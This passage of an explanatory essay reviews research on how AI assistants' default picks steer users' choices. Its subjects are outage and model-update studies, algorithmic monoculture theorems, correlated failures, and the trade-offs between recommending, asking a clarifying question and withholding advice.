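The figures are in log points, which are close to proportional changes when they are small. The curiosity result converts to an 18.3 percent fall in posts, with a *p*-value of 0.002. This fall is consistent with chatbots answering people's idle questions, but also with an existing decline, because these communities had been losing posts at almost exactly the same rate for years. The small *p*-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out the existing decline.

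The advice communities had no such drift on average, and their posts rose by an estimated 5.1 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that any decline was no larger than 3.4 percent, compared with published estimates of 8 to 25 percent for Reddit and Stack Overflow. The placebo dates allow a rough check. The largest upward drift at any of them was 0.093 log points. If drift had been that strong at ChatGPT's release, the true effect would have been a fall of about 4 percent, half the lowest published estimate.

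AI-written posts could have hidden a decline in human ones. Using a text detector, the researchers estimated that the share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. This is less than the 5.1 points needed to hide an 8.3 percent decline, but some of the estimates' intervals extended above 5.1 points, so this check is less decisive than the post counts.

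The study measures how often people post, not which options they choose, but its method also applies to advice defaults. A researcher could fit the Kaggle regression with pretend release dates in 2020 and 2021 to see how often a large change in trend appears without ChatGPT to cause it.

### What happens when ChatGPT is down

An outage briefly takes an assistant away at a moment users didn't choose. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that stock trading volume declined significantly during ChatGPT outages. The decline was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for companies with more "transient" institutional investors, which trade frequently. Trades also moved prices less and returns varied less, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a reduction in informed trading.

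Two articles from the researchers' university differ on how much trading fell. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts the decline at roughly 10 percent of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6 percent. The study covered eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. According to Chong, trading fell markedly only about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

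*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) used 21 outages from 2023 and 2024 to test whether retail investors, who are individuals rather than institutions, use the assistant and whether it leads them to the same choices. The study compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days, for the same stocks. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6 percent. This fall shows that investors use the assistant, but not that it leads them to the same choices.

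Stock prices also moved together less while ChatGPT was down. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1 percent of the variation in returns during outages, compared with 20.8 percent at the matched times. Across the whole market, the figures were 11.4 and 17.0 percent. Measures of disagreement among investors also rose. These results are consistent with ChatGPT giving many investors similar views, but the data contain no prompts, answers or individual accounts to confirm this.

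The study's placebo test assigned each outage to the day before. It found no significant effect on trading, but both estimates were negative, and one was close to significant at the 10% level (*t* = −1.64). Trading volume may therefore have been slightly low before the outages began. On the other hand, if some investors switched to another chatbot during an outage, the estimated effect would be too small.

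WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that retail investors' trades began to align with AI-derived signals about stocks almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and that the alignment fell away during outages. This comes closer to testing whether people follow an assistant's suggestions, because it compares the direction of their trades with the content of the advice.

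Outages are less useful for studying slower decisions. A developer choosing a database can wait two hours for the assistant to come back, and projects that already have a database will keep it. Longer interruptions are rare, but Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT was one. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that the ban made financial analysts' forecasts less accurate and increased their reliance on industry-specific information.

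### When a model's preferences change

A model update can change what an assistant suggests while most of its users stay the same. If its pick rate for an option goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and *f* stays the same, the expected change in the option's share is *f*(*p*₂ − *p*₁), which doesn't depend on the unobservable *b*. In Ong and Vikati's audit, for example, one Claude model picked the database tool Prisma 79 percent of the time, while a newer one always picked its rival Drizzle. With the earlier *f* of 0.24, Prisma's share of new projects would fall by 19 percentage points if everyone moved from the first model to the second.

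The main danger is that causation also runs the other way. A newer model may favor Drizzle because developers were already moving to it and the model's training data reflected that. A sudden change in the tools new projects use just after the update would be better evidence of the model's influence than a gradual one, particularly if there was no such change in categories where the model's pick stayed the same.

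In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) studied this effect in scientific writing. They had several generations of AI models rewrite or title 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and recorded which words each model favored. They then took word frequencies from an archive of more than 2.9 million papers and compared them with linear trends fitted to data from 2021 and earlier. Newer models favor "via" and "beyond" in titles, and both words began to clearly exceed their predicted frequencies only in 2025. In abstracts, "together" first became much rarer and then rapidly more common, which matches a difference in how older and newer models use the word.

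A steady change in writing style could explain a steady rise, but it is less likely to explain a reversal that matches one in the models. The evidence would be stronger if researchers listed the words and the expected direction of each change before looking at the papers. Geng and colleagues also use the logic of the share-shift formula in reverse, calculating from the human baseline and each model's preferences the mixture of human and AI text that best fits the observed frequencies of many words.

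When models have a distinctive preference, researchers can also look for it in the work of people who adopt AI. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, found that ten models rated companies' environmental and social performance as more important financially than professional investors did. Across more than 36,000 reports, analysts who began using AI became more optimistic about companies with good records on these issues and slightly less optimistic about those with poor ones. A general rise in optimism would not produce that pattern. But the analysts chose when to adopt AI, and their views may have been changing for other reasons.

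Researchers can use an update as a natural experiment only if they know when it happened, and companies don't always announce updates. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put the same questions to models repeatedly and found sudden, lasting shifts in their answers on three dates, only one of which matched a known update, to GPT-4o. Users may also change their behavior when the model changes. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined public chat logs and found that people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to phrase their requests differently, as if exploring a new tool. A change in users' choices could therefore come partly from a change in what they asked.

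### Randomized defaults

The company that runs an assistant can avoid most of these problems. It could take two options it considers equally suitable, randomly assign one to each user as the default for a given open request, and record what those users have in place months later. Popularity trends, news and seasons would affect both groups alike.

The remaining difficulty is that users influence one another. If an assistant suggests PostgreSQL to one developer and a rival database to a colleague on the same team, they will probably end up using the same one, and the experiment will understate the influence of the default. The company could reduce this problem by assigning whole organizations to one suggestion or the other, but it would then need many more users. Even then, the experiment would miss effects that spread through public tutorials and examples.

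Randomizing who has access to an assistant measures a different effect from randomizing which options it picks. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which gave some customer service workers an assistant that suggested replies. Of those with access, 17.9 percent never used it, while 6.2 percent used it in every chat. The study therefore estimates the effect of having access separately from the effect of using the assistant. If access raised an option's share by 5 percentage points across the whole workforce and half of the workers used the assistant, the effect among users would be 10 points, provided that access made no difference to the others.

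### What providers know and what outsiders can do

Providers have most of the inputs for the formula. They can see from their logs how many requests leave a given choice open, which model answered, what it picked and whether the user asked for something else. With a coding agent, they may also be able to see whether the chosen tool is still in the project in a later session. OpenAI's public usage data don't include any of this. Providers know less about what people do after leaving the conversation, and nothing about people who never use their product.

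Without those logs, an outsider can still set an upper limit on the effect. If 60 percent of developers use an assistant, the rise in the original example can't exceed 0.6 × 0.44, or about 26 percentage points, even if every user leaves the choice open and follows the pick. This limit depends on the assumed *b*, so it is best to report it for a range of *b* values.

Researchers can also use browsing records shared by panels of volunteers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses households' browsing in 2021 to predict which would benefit from ChatGPT and adopt it, then estimates how adoption changed their later browsing. This avoids directly comparing people who chose to adopt it with people who didn't. The estimate relies on the assumption that households' 2021 browsing is unrelated to other changes in their browsing after 2022, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

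For software, researchers can count what developers choose in new public projects. Download counts are less reliable because much of the traffic is automated. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), an experiment on downloads from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, counts downloads as human if they were made with pip, the standard installer. Coding agents and automated tests can also run pip, so this count may still include many installations that no person chose.

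Outside researchers could send the same open requests to the main assistants every week and record the date of any change in their picks. For each change, they would state in advance which option should gain among new public projects and which should lose, then compare the results with categories where the pick did not change. They would also repeat the analysis at earlier dates, as Ibrahim and Zaki did, to see how large an effect ordinary drift can produce. The study would not cover private company code, where the mix of users and the number of choices they leave open could be quite different.

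## Judging whether convergence on one option does harm

An estimate of how far an assistant has shifted people's choices doesn't show whether the shift was bad. If developers stop storing passwords as readable text because their assistants always suggest something safer, convergence has helped. Teams that use the same date format can exchange data without converting it, and more people can answer questions about a popular tool. But convergence can do harm when an option has limited capacity. If an assistant sends every visitor to the same small restaurant, most of them won't get a table.

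It therefore helps to ask whether people gain by matching one another or by differing. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do each by giving people and 16 models open-ended prompts, such as naming a city. When the aim was to give the same answer as another player of the same kind, two copies of a model agreed 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for two people. When the aim was to give a different answer, the copies still agreed 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern less strongly. This suggests that assistants may be good at settling on a shared standard but poor at spreading people across restaurants, even when that is the goal.

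Four questions help to separate harmless convergence from the harmful kind.

| Question | Less worrying | More worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Do people gain by matching? | Yes, as with a file format | No, because places are limited |
| Is the option better than what people would have chosen? | Tests or experience show that it is | Its main advantage is that it was common in the training data |
| Would failures happen together? | Each project fails for its own reasons | One flaw would affect everyone at once |
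| Can people still discover something better? | Some users keep trying alternatives | Almost nobody does |

The answers can conflict. A widely used encryption library may be the best one available, and a flaw in it would still affect everyone.

### How a more accurate adviser can leave everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model, making their choices and errors correlated. The usual worry is a rare disaster, like a disease that destroys a crop every farmer has planted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens.

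In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own reviewer or a more accurate algorithm. The reviewers make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Hiring Ana is worth 100 to either of two firms, hiring Ben is worth 50, and hiring Carl is worth nothing. A ranking is either correct or mistakenly puts Ana last. A firm's own reviewer makes this mistake 20 percent of the time, and the algorithm 5 percent of the time.

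- **Both firms use the algorithm.** They miss Ana whenever it makes the mistake, which is 5 percent of the time.
- **Both firms use their own reviewers.** They miss Ana only if both reviewers make the mistake, which is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent of the time.

When the firms miss Ana, they hire Carl instead and lose 100. Their combined average is therefore 145 with the algorithm and 146 with their own reviewers. The table shows why they use the algorithm anyway.

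| This firm uses | Its average if the rival uses its own reviewer | Its average if the rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewer | 73.00 | 70.75 |
| The algorithm | 78.25 | 72.50 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it and average 72.50, although they would average 73 if neither did. The algorithm makes a quarter as many mistakes as a reviewer, but two separate reviewers give the firms two chances to notice Ana.

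Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the reviewers are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

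The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that, if one firm uses it, the other does equally well with the algorithm or its own reviewer. A firm using its own reviewer does better when its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives both firms a reason to use it, even though they would still do better if neither did.

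In the example, the result holds only when the algorithm's error rate is between 4 and about 7.7 percent. Below 4 percent, the firms do better if both use the algorithm than if neither does. Above about 7.7 percent, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would keep its own reviewer. The result can also fail under some patterns of error. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a standard ranking model in which sharing an algorithm has no effect, and a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better sharing its rival's ranking than using an equally accurate independent one.

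### How large the loss can be

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were small. In one example, the firms' hires were worth about 4 percent less with the algorithm, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that when each firm uses the source of advice that is best for it given what the others use, the best achievable total is at most twice the total the firms get. This limit holds for any number of firms and sources. In the example with Ana, the best total is 149, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own reviewer. The firms get 145, so the ratio is 149/145, or about 1.03.

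The argument compares the firms' actual hires with the hires they would make under the best arrangement. Suppose at least half the value of the best hires lies in people whom another firm hired earlier. Those people were still hired, so the firms have kept at least half the value. Otherwise, more than half the value was still available when each firm's turn came, and the firms could have expected at least that much by switching sources. Since no firm gains by switching, together they must already be getting at least as much.

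The limit of 2 requires each source to be at least as likely to put the better of two candidates ahead as behind. If a biased source can make the wrong order up to 1/(1 − δ) times as likely as the right one, the limit becomes:

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

When the wrong order can be twice as likely, δ is 0.5 and the limit is 5. If the bias is unrestricted, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

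Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring, but a limit of 2 still allows the firms to lose half the possible value. The result also assumes that firms have compared their sources of advice. A developer who doesn't know that the assistant chose a database hasn't compared anything, so the guarantee may not cover many of the defaults that assistants' suggestions create. The theorem also applies more naturally to job candidates or hotel rooms than to databases, because only one firm can hire Ana but any number of developers can use PostgreSQL. With databases, the bigger danger is that everyone's choice fails at once.

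### When one flaw affects everyone

Suppose 1,000 projects each have a 1 percent chance of failing because of a serious flaw. On average, 10 will fail, whether the flaws are independent or come from one component that all the projects share. If the flaws are independent, between 4 and 16 projects will fail about 96 percent of the time. If they come from the shared component, there is a 99 percent chance that no projects will fail and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will.

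Most markets fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* projects are divided among options with an effective number *N*, and each option has an independent chance *q* of a flaw that disables every project using it, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

*n*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*)

The average is 10 in every case, but the standard deviation for the 1,000 projects is about 99 if they all use the same option and 3 if each uses a different one. With 2.4 effective options, as in Ong and Vikati's database picks, it is 64. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number of options, so halving it takes four times as many effective options.

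Sharing an option may still be the better choice. If the shared component has only a 0.5 percent chance of a flaw, the average number of failures falls from 10 to 5. Sharing then does less harm on average unless each failure does more than twice as much harm when all the projects fail together. It might, because the specialists who repair such failures would all be busy and customers would have no working alternative. But a single fix might repair every project. Assistants can create the risk of simultaneous failure by suggesting the same vulnerable version of a library to many developers.

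### Popular options and future training data

Convergence could also reinforce itself. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) proposes that popular languages get better AI support because they are common in the training data, which leads more people to use them and produces more training data. It cites the finding by Twist and colleagues that models chose Python for 58 percent of speed-critical tasks, though other languages may have suited those tasks better. That finding shows that models favor a popular language, but not that code written with their help makes later models favor it more.

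The share-shift formula shows what the loop would require. If *s* is a tool's share of the training data and *p*(*s*) is the pick rate that results, the tool's next share is:

(1 − *f*)*b* + *f* × *p*(*s*)

Suppose a tool starts with a 60 percent share, and 60 percent of people would choose it without an assistant. If the assistant picks tools exactly in proportion to their shares, the tool stays at 60 percent no matter how many people follow the assistant.

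The tool's share grows only if the model exaggerates the tool's popularity. Suppose *p*(*s*) is *s*²/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²), so that a tool with a 60 percent share of the training data gets 69 percent of the model's picks. If 24 percent of choices follow the assistant, the tool's share levels off at about 64 percent. If 80 percent do, it reaches about 91 percent. Strong lock-in therefore requires both a model that exaggerates popularity and many people who follow it.

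This calculation holds *b* constant. The effect would be larger if people who don't use an assistant also copied what had become common. But newer models can favor newer tools, as when Claude's pick changed from Prisma to Drizzle. Researchers could test whether a model exaggerates tools' popularity by comparing how often it picks each tool with that tool's share of existing projects when the model's training data ended.

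### A market where popular options fill up

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each company had limited capacity, raised its price when demand exceeded it, and collected ratings from completed shipments.

With agents running on OpenAI's GPT, the three most popular carriers received 79 percent of first choices on the first day and 42 percent by the end of the month. Random choice would have given them 18 percent. Their share fell because they filled up, so agents tried other carriers, including newcomers with no ratings. This shift cost the shippers money, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their average gain per load halved.

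Showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left worked better. Compared with ten ordinary runs, it cut the top three carriers' final share from 46 to 29 percent and raised shippers' average gain from 0.19 to 0.41. The agents could avoid full carriers from the start, so fewer loads went undelivered.

Dividing the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini lowered the top three's share only to 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a market where the researchers compared the three models, all three had the same favorite on the first day. Using several vendors therefore doesn't guarantee variety, though five runs may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

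The agents all worked from the same prompt template, so real companies would probably converge less. A carrier's reliability also had no effect on whether goods arrived, which means the simulation can't show whether the agents converged on good carriers.

### Accurate shortlists that lead to worse purchases

Assistants can also change prices and the comparisons people make. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant that knows each customer's preferences and recommends the two products whose value to the customer most exceeds their price. Customers then compare the two themselves, but focus too much on price or quality, whichever differs more proportionally.

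Suppose a customer focused on price counts quality at only 60 percent of its value. The prices here are invented and do not come from the model.

| | Value to the customer | Price | How good a deal it seems | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the assistant** | | | | |
| Premium blender | $100 | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| Basic blender | $40 | $10 | $14 | $30 |
| **With the assistant** | | | | |
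| Premium blender | $100 | $38 | $22 | $62 |
| Mid-range blender | $80 | $22 | $26 | $58 |

Without the assistant, the customer buys the premium blender and gains $60. The assistant adds a mid-range blender from another seller, and competition lowers the price of the premium one. The customer now buys the mid-range blender and gains $58, which is $2 less, even though the best product has become cheaper and the assistant has ranked it first.

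In the model, consumers as a group still gain if the shop sells the high-quality and low-quality products. If it sells the high-quality and mid-range ones, the assistant can raise both prices, because the mid-range seller may give up budget customers rather than cut its price for everyone. An agent that directly chooses the best product removes the misleading comparison, but sellers may respond by raising prices. The model doesn't show how often any of this happens, but it gives auditors a reason to check what people buy and how much they pay, as well as whether the assistant ranks products accurately.

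### Objections about exclusion, agency and discovery

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the common criticism of monoculture that a candidate rejected by one shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. They argue that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will miss out however firms rank them. The runner-up at one firm can also be the next firm's top remaining choice, because the first firm has already hired its favorite. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether the firms share a ranking (2 of 6 possible rankings) or rank independently (12 of 36 possible pairs of rankings).

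This refutes the claim that monoculture in itself leaves more people without jobs, but it depends on a fixed number of jobs and on each person taking only one. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that every film award could go to the same actor. Software is more like film awards than jobs, because every developer can use the same database and its rivals may get no new users.

Hedden and Raghavan find that relying on a single algorithm can increase or reduce both people's control over their prospects and their reasons to game the system, so neither concern is a general objection to it. Separate algorithms reward people who can send more applications, for example, and a candidate can still game one firm's algorithm. Particular cases can still be troubling. A vendor has more reason to tailor its documentation to one assistant if doing so could win it most of a market than if it must appeal to several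 assistants.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. If everyone picks whatever looks best so far, a good option with a few unlucky early results may never be tried again. Groups that don't share results are less likely to all make that mistake. They prove that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to miss the best option. The proof assumes that anyone can choose any option, so it applies better to choosing software than to hiring.

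Even so, the remedy could be one algorithm that combines many independent judgments. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, such an algorithm chose better candidates than separate algorithms did. In the example with Ana, a shared system that put her first if either reviewer or the algorithm did would miss her only 0.2 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05). Building such a system may take too much work, since someone still has to produce the independent judgments. With less work, an assistant could suggest alternatives some of the time. Users who ignore its advice can also help, because their results show how other options perform.

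### How much agreement is too much

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions the evidence that AI models agree more than they should. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of the questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60 percent of the rest right. They would then agree on 76 percent of the questions, even if their errors on the harder half were independent.

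When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement among 72 language models disappeared, and some of it reversed. The result also depended on which models they included. OpenAI's models seemed unusually alike only when the analysis included other companies' models. A sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement, so Jo and colleagues advise researchers to justify their baseline and report whether other reasonable baselines change the result.

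High agreement alone does not show that models share a hidden bias, but the risk of simultaneous failure remains. If every assistant gives the same wrong answer to a difficult security question, the projects that rely on it will have the same flaw, whether the cause was shared training data or the difficulty of the question. To estimate the damage, researchers need to know how many projects have the flaw rather than how much agreement to expect.

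## Deciding when to recommend, ask or offer several options

How well one suggestion serves a group of people depends largely on how much their needs differ, and a designer can plan for that. When a request leaves a choice open, an assistant can respond in at least six ways.

| Response | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation for everyone | Most users need the same thing, or know less about the choice than the assistant does | People with unusual needs have to notice the mismatch themselves |
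| A recommendation tailored to the person | The context reliably shows what the person needs | A wrong guess sounds just as personal as a right one |
| A clarifying question | Needs differ, mistakes are costly and the user knows the answer | It interrupts everyone, including people the usual pick would have suited |
| Several options without a favorite | The user will recognize the right option on seeing it | Comparing them takes time and some knowledge |
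| A varied or random pick | The options are about equally good and convergence would do harm | Two people with the same request get different answers |
| No advice | The assistant has no good basis for a pick, or the user has a firm view | People who needed help don't get it |

A designer can also have the assistant combine these approaches. For example, the assistant can say "Use PostgreSQL, unless the app has to work offline", so that users whose app does have to work offline know to say so.

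### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant always suggests the same option, and 30 percent of users need a different one. Of those, 60 percent notice and fix the problem, losing 2 units (minutes or dollars, for example), and the rest lose 10. These numbers are invented. A user who gets the wrong option loses an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 units, so the average loss across all users is 0.3 × 5.2 = 1.56. Asking every user a question would be better if it always led to the right option and each user lost only 1 unit by answering.

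If only 10 percent of users need something else, the default has an expected loss of 0.52, which is lower than the loss from asking. The two are equal when about 19 percent of users (1/5.2) need something else.

In general, asking is better when:

*m*(*rF* + (1 − *r*)*H*) > *q*

Here *m* is the share of users who need something else, *r* is the fraction of them who notice and fix the problem, *F* is the loss from fixing it, *H* is the loss if they don't, and *q* is the loss from asking the question. The table shows how the break-even share moves when one assumption changes.

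| Assumption | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Original example | 19% |
| Only 30 percent of affected users notice the problem | 13% |
| An unnoticed mistake costs 100 instead of 10 | 2.4% |
| The assistant remembers the answer and uses it for ten requests | 1.9% |
| Only half of the users with unusual needs can answer the question correctly | 38% |

A question that nearly everyone will find unnecessary can still be worth asking if it could prevent a rare but very serious mistake. But asking does little good if the people who most need to answer don't know how.

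Tailoring the recommendation can make asking unnecessary. If the assistant can identify half of the people with unusual needs from context, only 15 percent of users still get the wrong option, and the loss falls to 0.78. But if it also wrongly tailors the recommendation for about 6 percent of everyone else, the loss rises to 1, and tailoring is no better than asking. Naming the exception in the recommendation could also work. If that raised the share of affected users who notice that the default doesn't suit them from 60 to 90 percent, the loss from the original default would be 0.84, plus the time it takes to read the extra words.

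A company can't tell from override rates alone which case it is in. In the original example, 18 percent of users override the suggestion (0.3 × 0.6). The rate would also be 18 percent if 20 percent of users needed something else and 90 percent of those noticed, but the loss from the default would then be only 0.56, and asking would waste time. To find out, the company could ask a small random sample of users the question and see how many need a different option.

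### When people should have to choose

Unlike the calculation above, the economic theory of optimal defaults accounts for people who put off changing a default they know doesn't suit them. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) developed the theory in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* after studying an American financial company that had unintentionally tested a third way of enrolling employees in a pension.

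Until November 1997, the company required new employees to say on a form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. Only about 5 percent failed to return it. The company then replaced the form with a phone line they could call at any time to join. Three months after being hired, 69 percent of employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41 percent of those who could call. The phone group took 30 months to reach 69 percent. The deadline didn't seem to make people choose carelessly, since they contributed at about the same rates as similar employees under the phone system did after 30 months.

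The company changed other things at the same time, including the range of funds. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive. If they are right, the comparison understates the effect of having to choose. They could not separate that effect from any effect of replacing paper with a phone call.

Their model explains when such a requirement is a good idea. Each period, an employee who is not at their ideal savings rate can switch to it or wait. Switching takes effort, which varies from one period to the next, and waiting causes a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the default and the ideal rate. If *L* is the loss per period, an employee's expected total cost is:

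average effort when they switch + *L* × (chance of waiting / chance of switching)

The table compares a patient person with a procrastinator who counts future effort and losses at half their value. It assumes that the effort is equally likely to be anything from 0.25 to 1.75, and that each period of waiting brings a loss of a third of a unit. The fraction in parentheses is the average number of periods each person waits.

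| | Switches when effort is below | Average effort | Loss while waiting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient person | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Procrastinator | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Anyone who has to choose at once | | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Patient people are better off with a default because they can save effort by waiting for a convenient moment to choose, but procrastinators wait too long and would be better off having to choose.

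A default does the most harm to procrastinators whose ideal is far enough from it that they lose a lot by staying, but not so far that they switch at once. Those whose ideal is very close to the default lose little by staying, and those whose ideal is very far away switch immediately because staying would lose them so much. A default in the middle works well when everyone wants roughly the same thing, because it is close to everyone's ideal. When needs differ widely, it leaves many people losing a lot but still putting off the switch, so requiring everyone to choose can be better. If people procrastinate badly enough, requiring a choice is better even when their needs are fairly similar.

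If needs differ but people procrastinate only a little, the best policy is an "offset" default, set near one end of the range of needs. People at the far end find it so unsuitable that they change it immediately, while people near it can take their time. A good default can therefore sometimes have a high override rate.

Carroll and colleagues assume in their model that people know what is best for them and don't take the default as advice. They consider this reasonable for how much to save but not for which funds to buy, because many employees know little about funds and follow the company's lead. They suggest that a company could require employees to choose a contribution rate and invest the money in a default fund unless they pick another. An assistant could similarly ask a developer how long visitors should stay logged in, but choose the password storage method on its own.

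Procrastination is probably a smaller problem with assistants than with pensions. A developer who doesn't know that the assistant chose a database isn't putting off changing it. The theory applies best when the user has seen the choice and plans to come back to it, as with a drafted itinerary whose dates are a guess. Leaving the dates blank would make the user choose them.

### Withholding some of the advice

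If an assistant sometimes declines to give advice, people may treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

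The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions selected at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to switch to a good option they had not chosen.

Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3 percent of those whose advice was sometimes missing accepted the later recommendations, compared with 38.2 percent of those who had received advice every time. Among everyone else, 68.1 percent of those with missing advice accepted, compared with 73.4 percent of those with complete advice, a difference that could be due to chance. People's performance on their first answers did not predict how they responded to missing advice, so their belief in their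 own skill seems to have mattered instead.

The gap among self-rated experts arose mainly because constant advice tired them, or at least made them less willing to take it. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 56.7 to 41.4 percent over the session in the group that always got advice, but rose slightly, from 60.6 to 67.2 percent, in the group whose advice was sometimes missing. Self-rated experts in the second group also reported less mental effort. But in the study's analysis, reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference remains unexplained.

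Needless disagreement from the AI might explain some of it. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the AI told the other group to pick the second good option, even if they had already picked the first. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts the AI disagreed with more accepted less advice later, but with so few experts, the check could easily have missed an effect.

The study supports advising less often when users are confident in their own judgment. It gives no reason to withhold advice from people who leave a choice open because they don't know what to pick, since they probably resemble the other participants more closely. The AI withheld advice at random, so the results don't show what happens when an assistant stays silent only where it is likely to be wrong.

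### Asking for a reason before accepting

A designer can keep the recommendation but make users think more before accepting it. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound. The other four were deliberately flawed, and included a made-up theory with fictitious references and a data source unrelated to the project.

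All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason each time. Those who gave reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for those who didn't. The two groups accepted sound suggestions about equally often (86 and 81 percent), so the requirement made students more selective without making them much less willing to accept good suggestions.

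Splitting the list into separate decisions may not have been enough to make students less likely to accept every suggestion. In a third group, which could accept the whole list with one choice, 32 percent did so. Of the students who had to click through the suggestions one by one without giving reasons, 31 percent accepted all eight. Of those who had to give reasons, 16 percent did, but the difference between these last two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

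Many of the students' reasons had little substance. They justified flawed suggestions with phrases like "worth adding", and some pasted the same few words into every box. They were good at spotting faulty logic but often missed problems that depended on the context of their own proposal, even though users are best placed to catch those.

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent on the decisions was about five minutes when reasons were required and two minutes when they weren't. The requirement helped each student avoid about one flawed suggestion (4 × 0.24), which is worth the extra time when half the suggestions are bad. If only one in 20 were bad and the effect stayed the same size, a user would spend about an extra half hour over ten lists to avoid one flawed suggestion. It therefore makes more sense to require reasons for a few choices that are hard to reverse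 than for every suggestion.

### What the companies' own rules say

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. Some defaults, such as tone, can change with the context, while others, such as objectivity, change only if someone explicitly asks. The *Model Spec* (2025) says OpenAI prefers the more flexible kind where possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

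In the 2025 version, OpenAI also told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". When an agent fills in missing details itself, OpenAI wants it to favor reversible actions and avoid bad surprises, while still finishing the task quickly. These are the same considerations as in the recommend-or-ask calculation, but without a threshold, so "as appropriate" could mean asking when 5 percent of users need something different or when 50 percent do.

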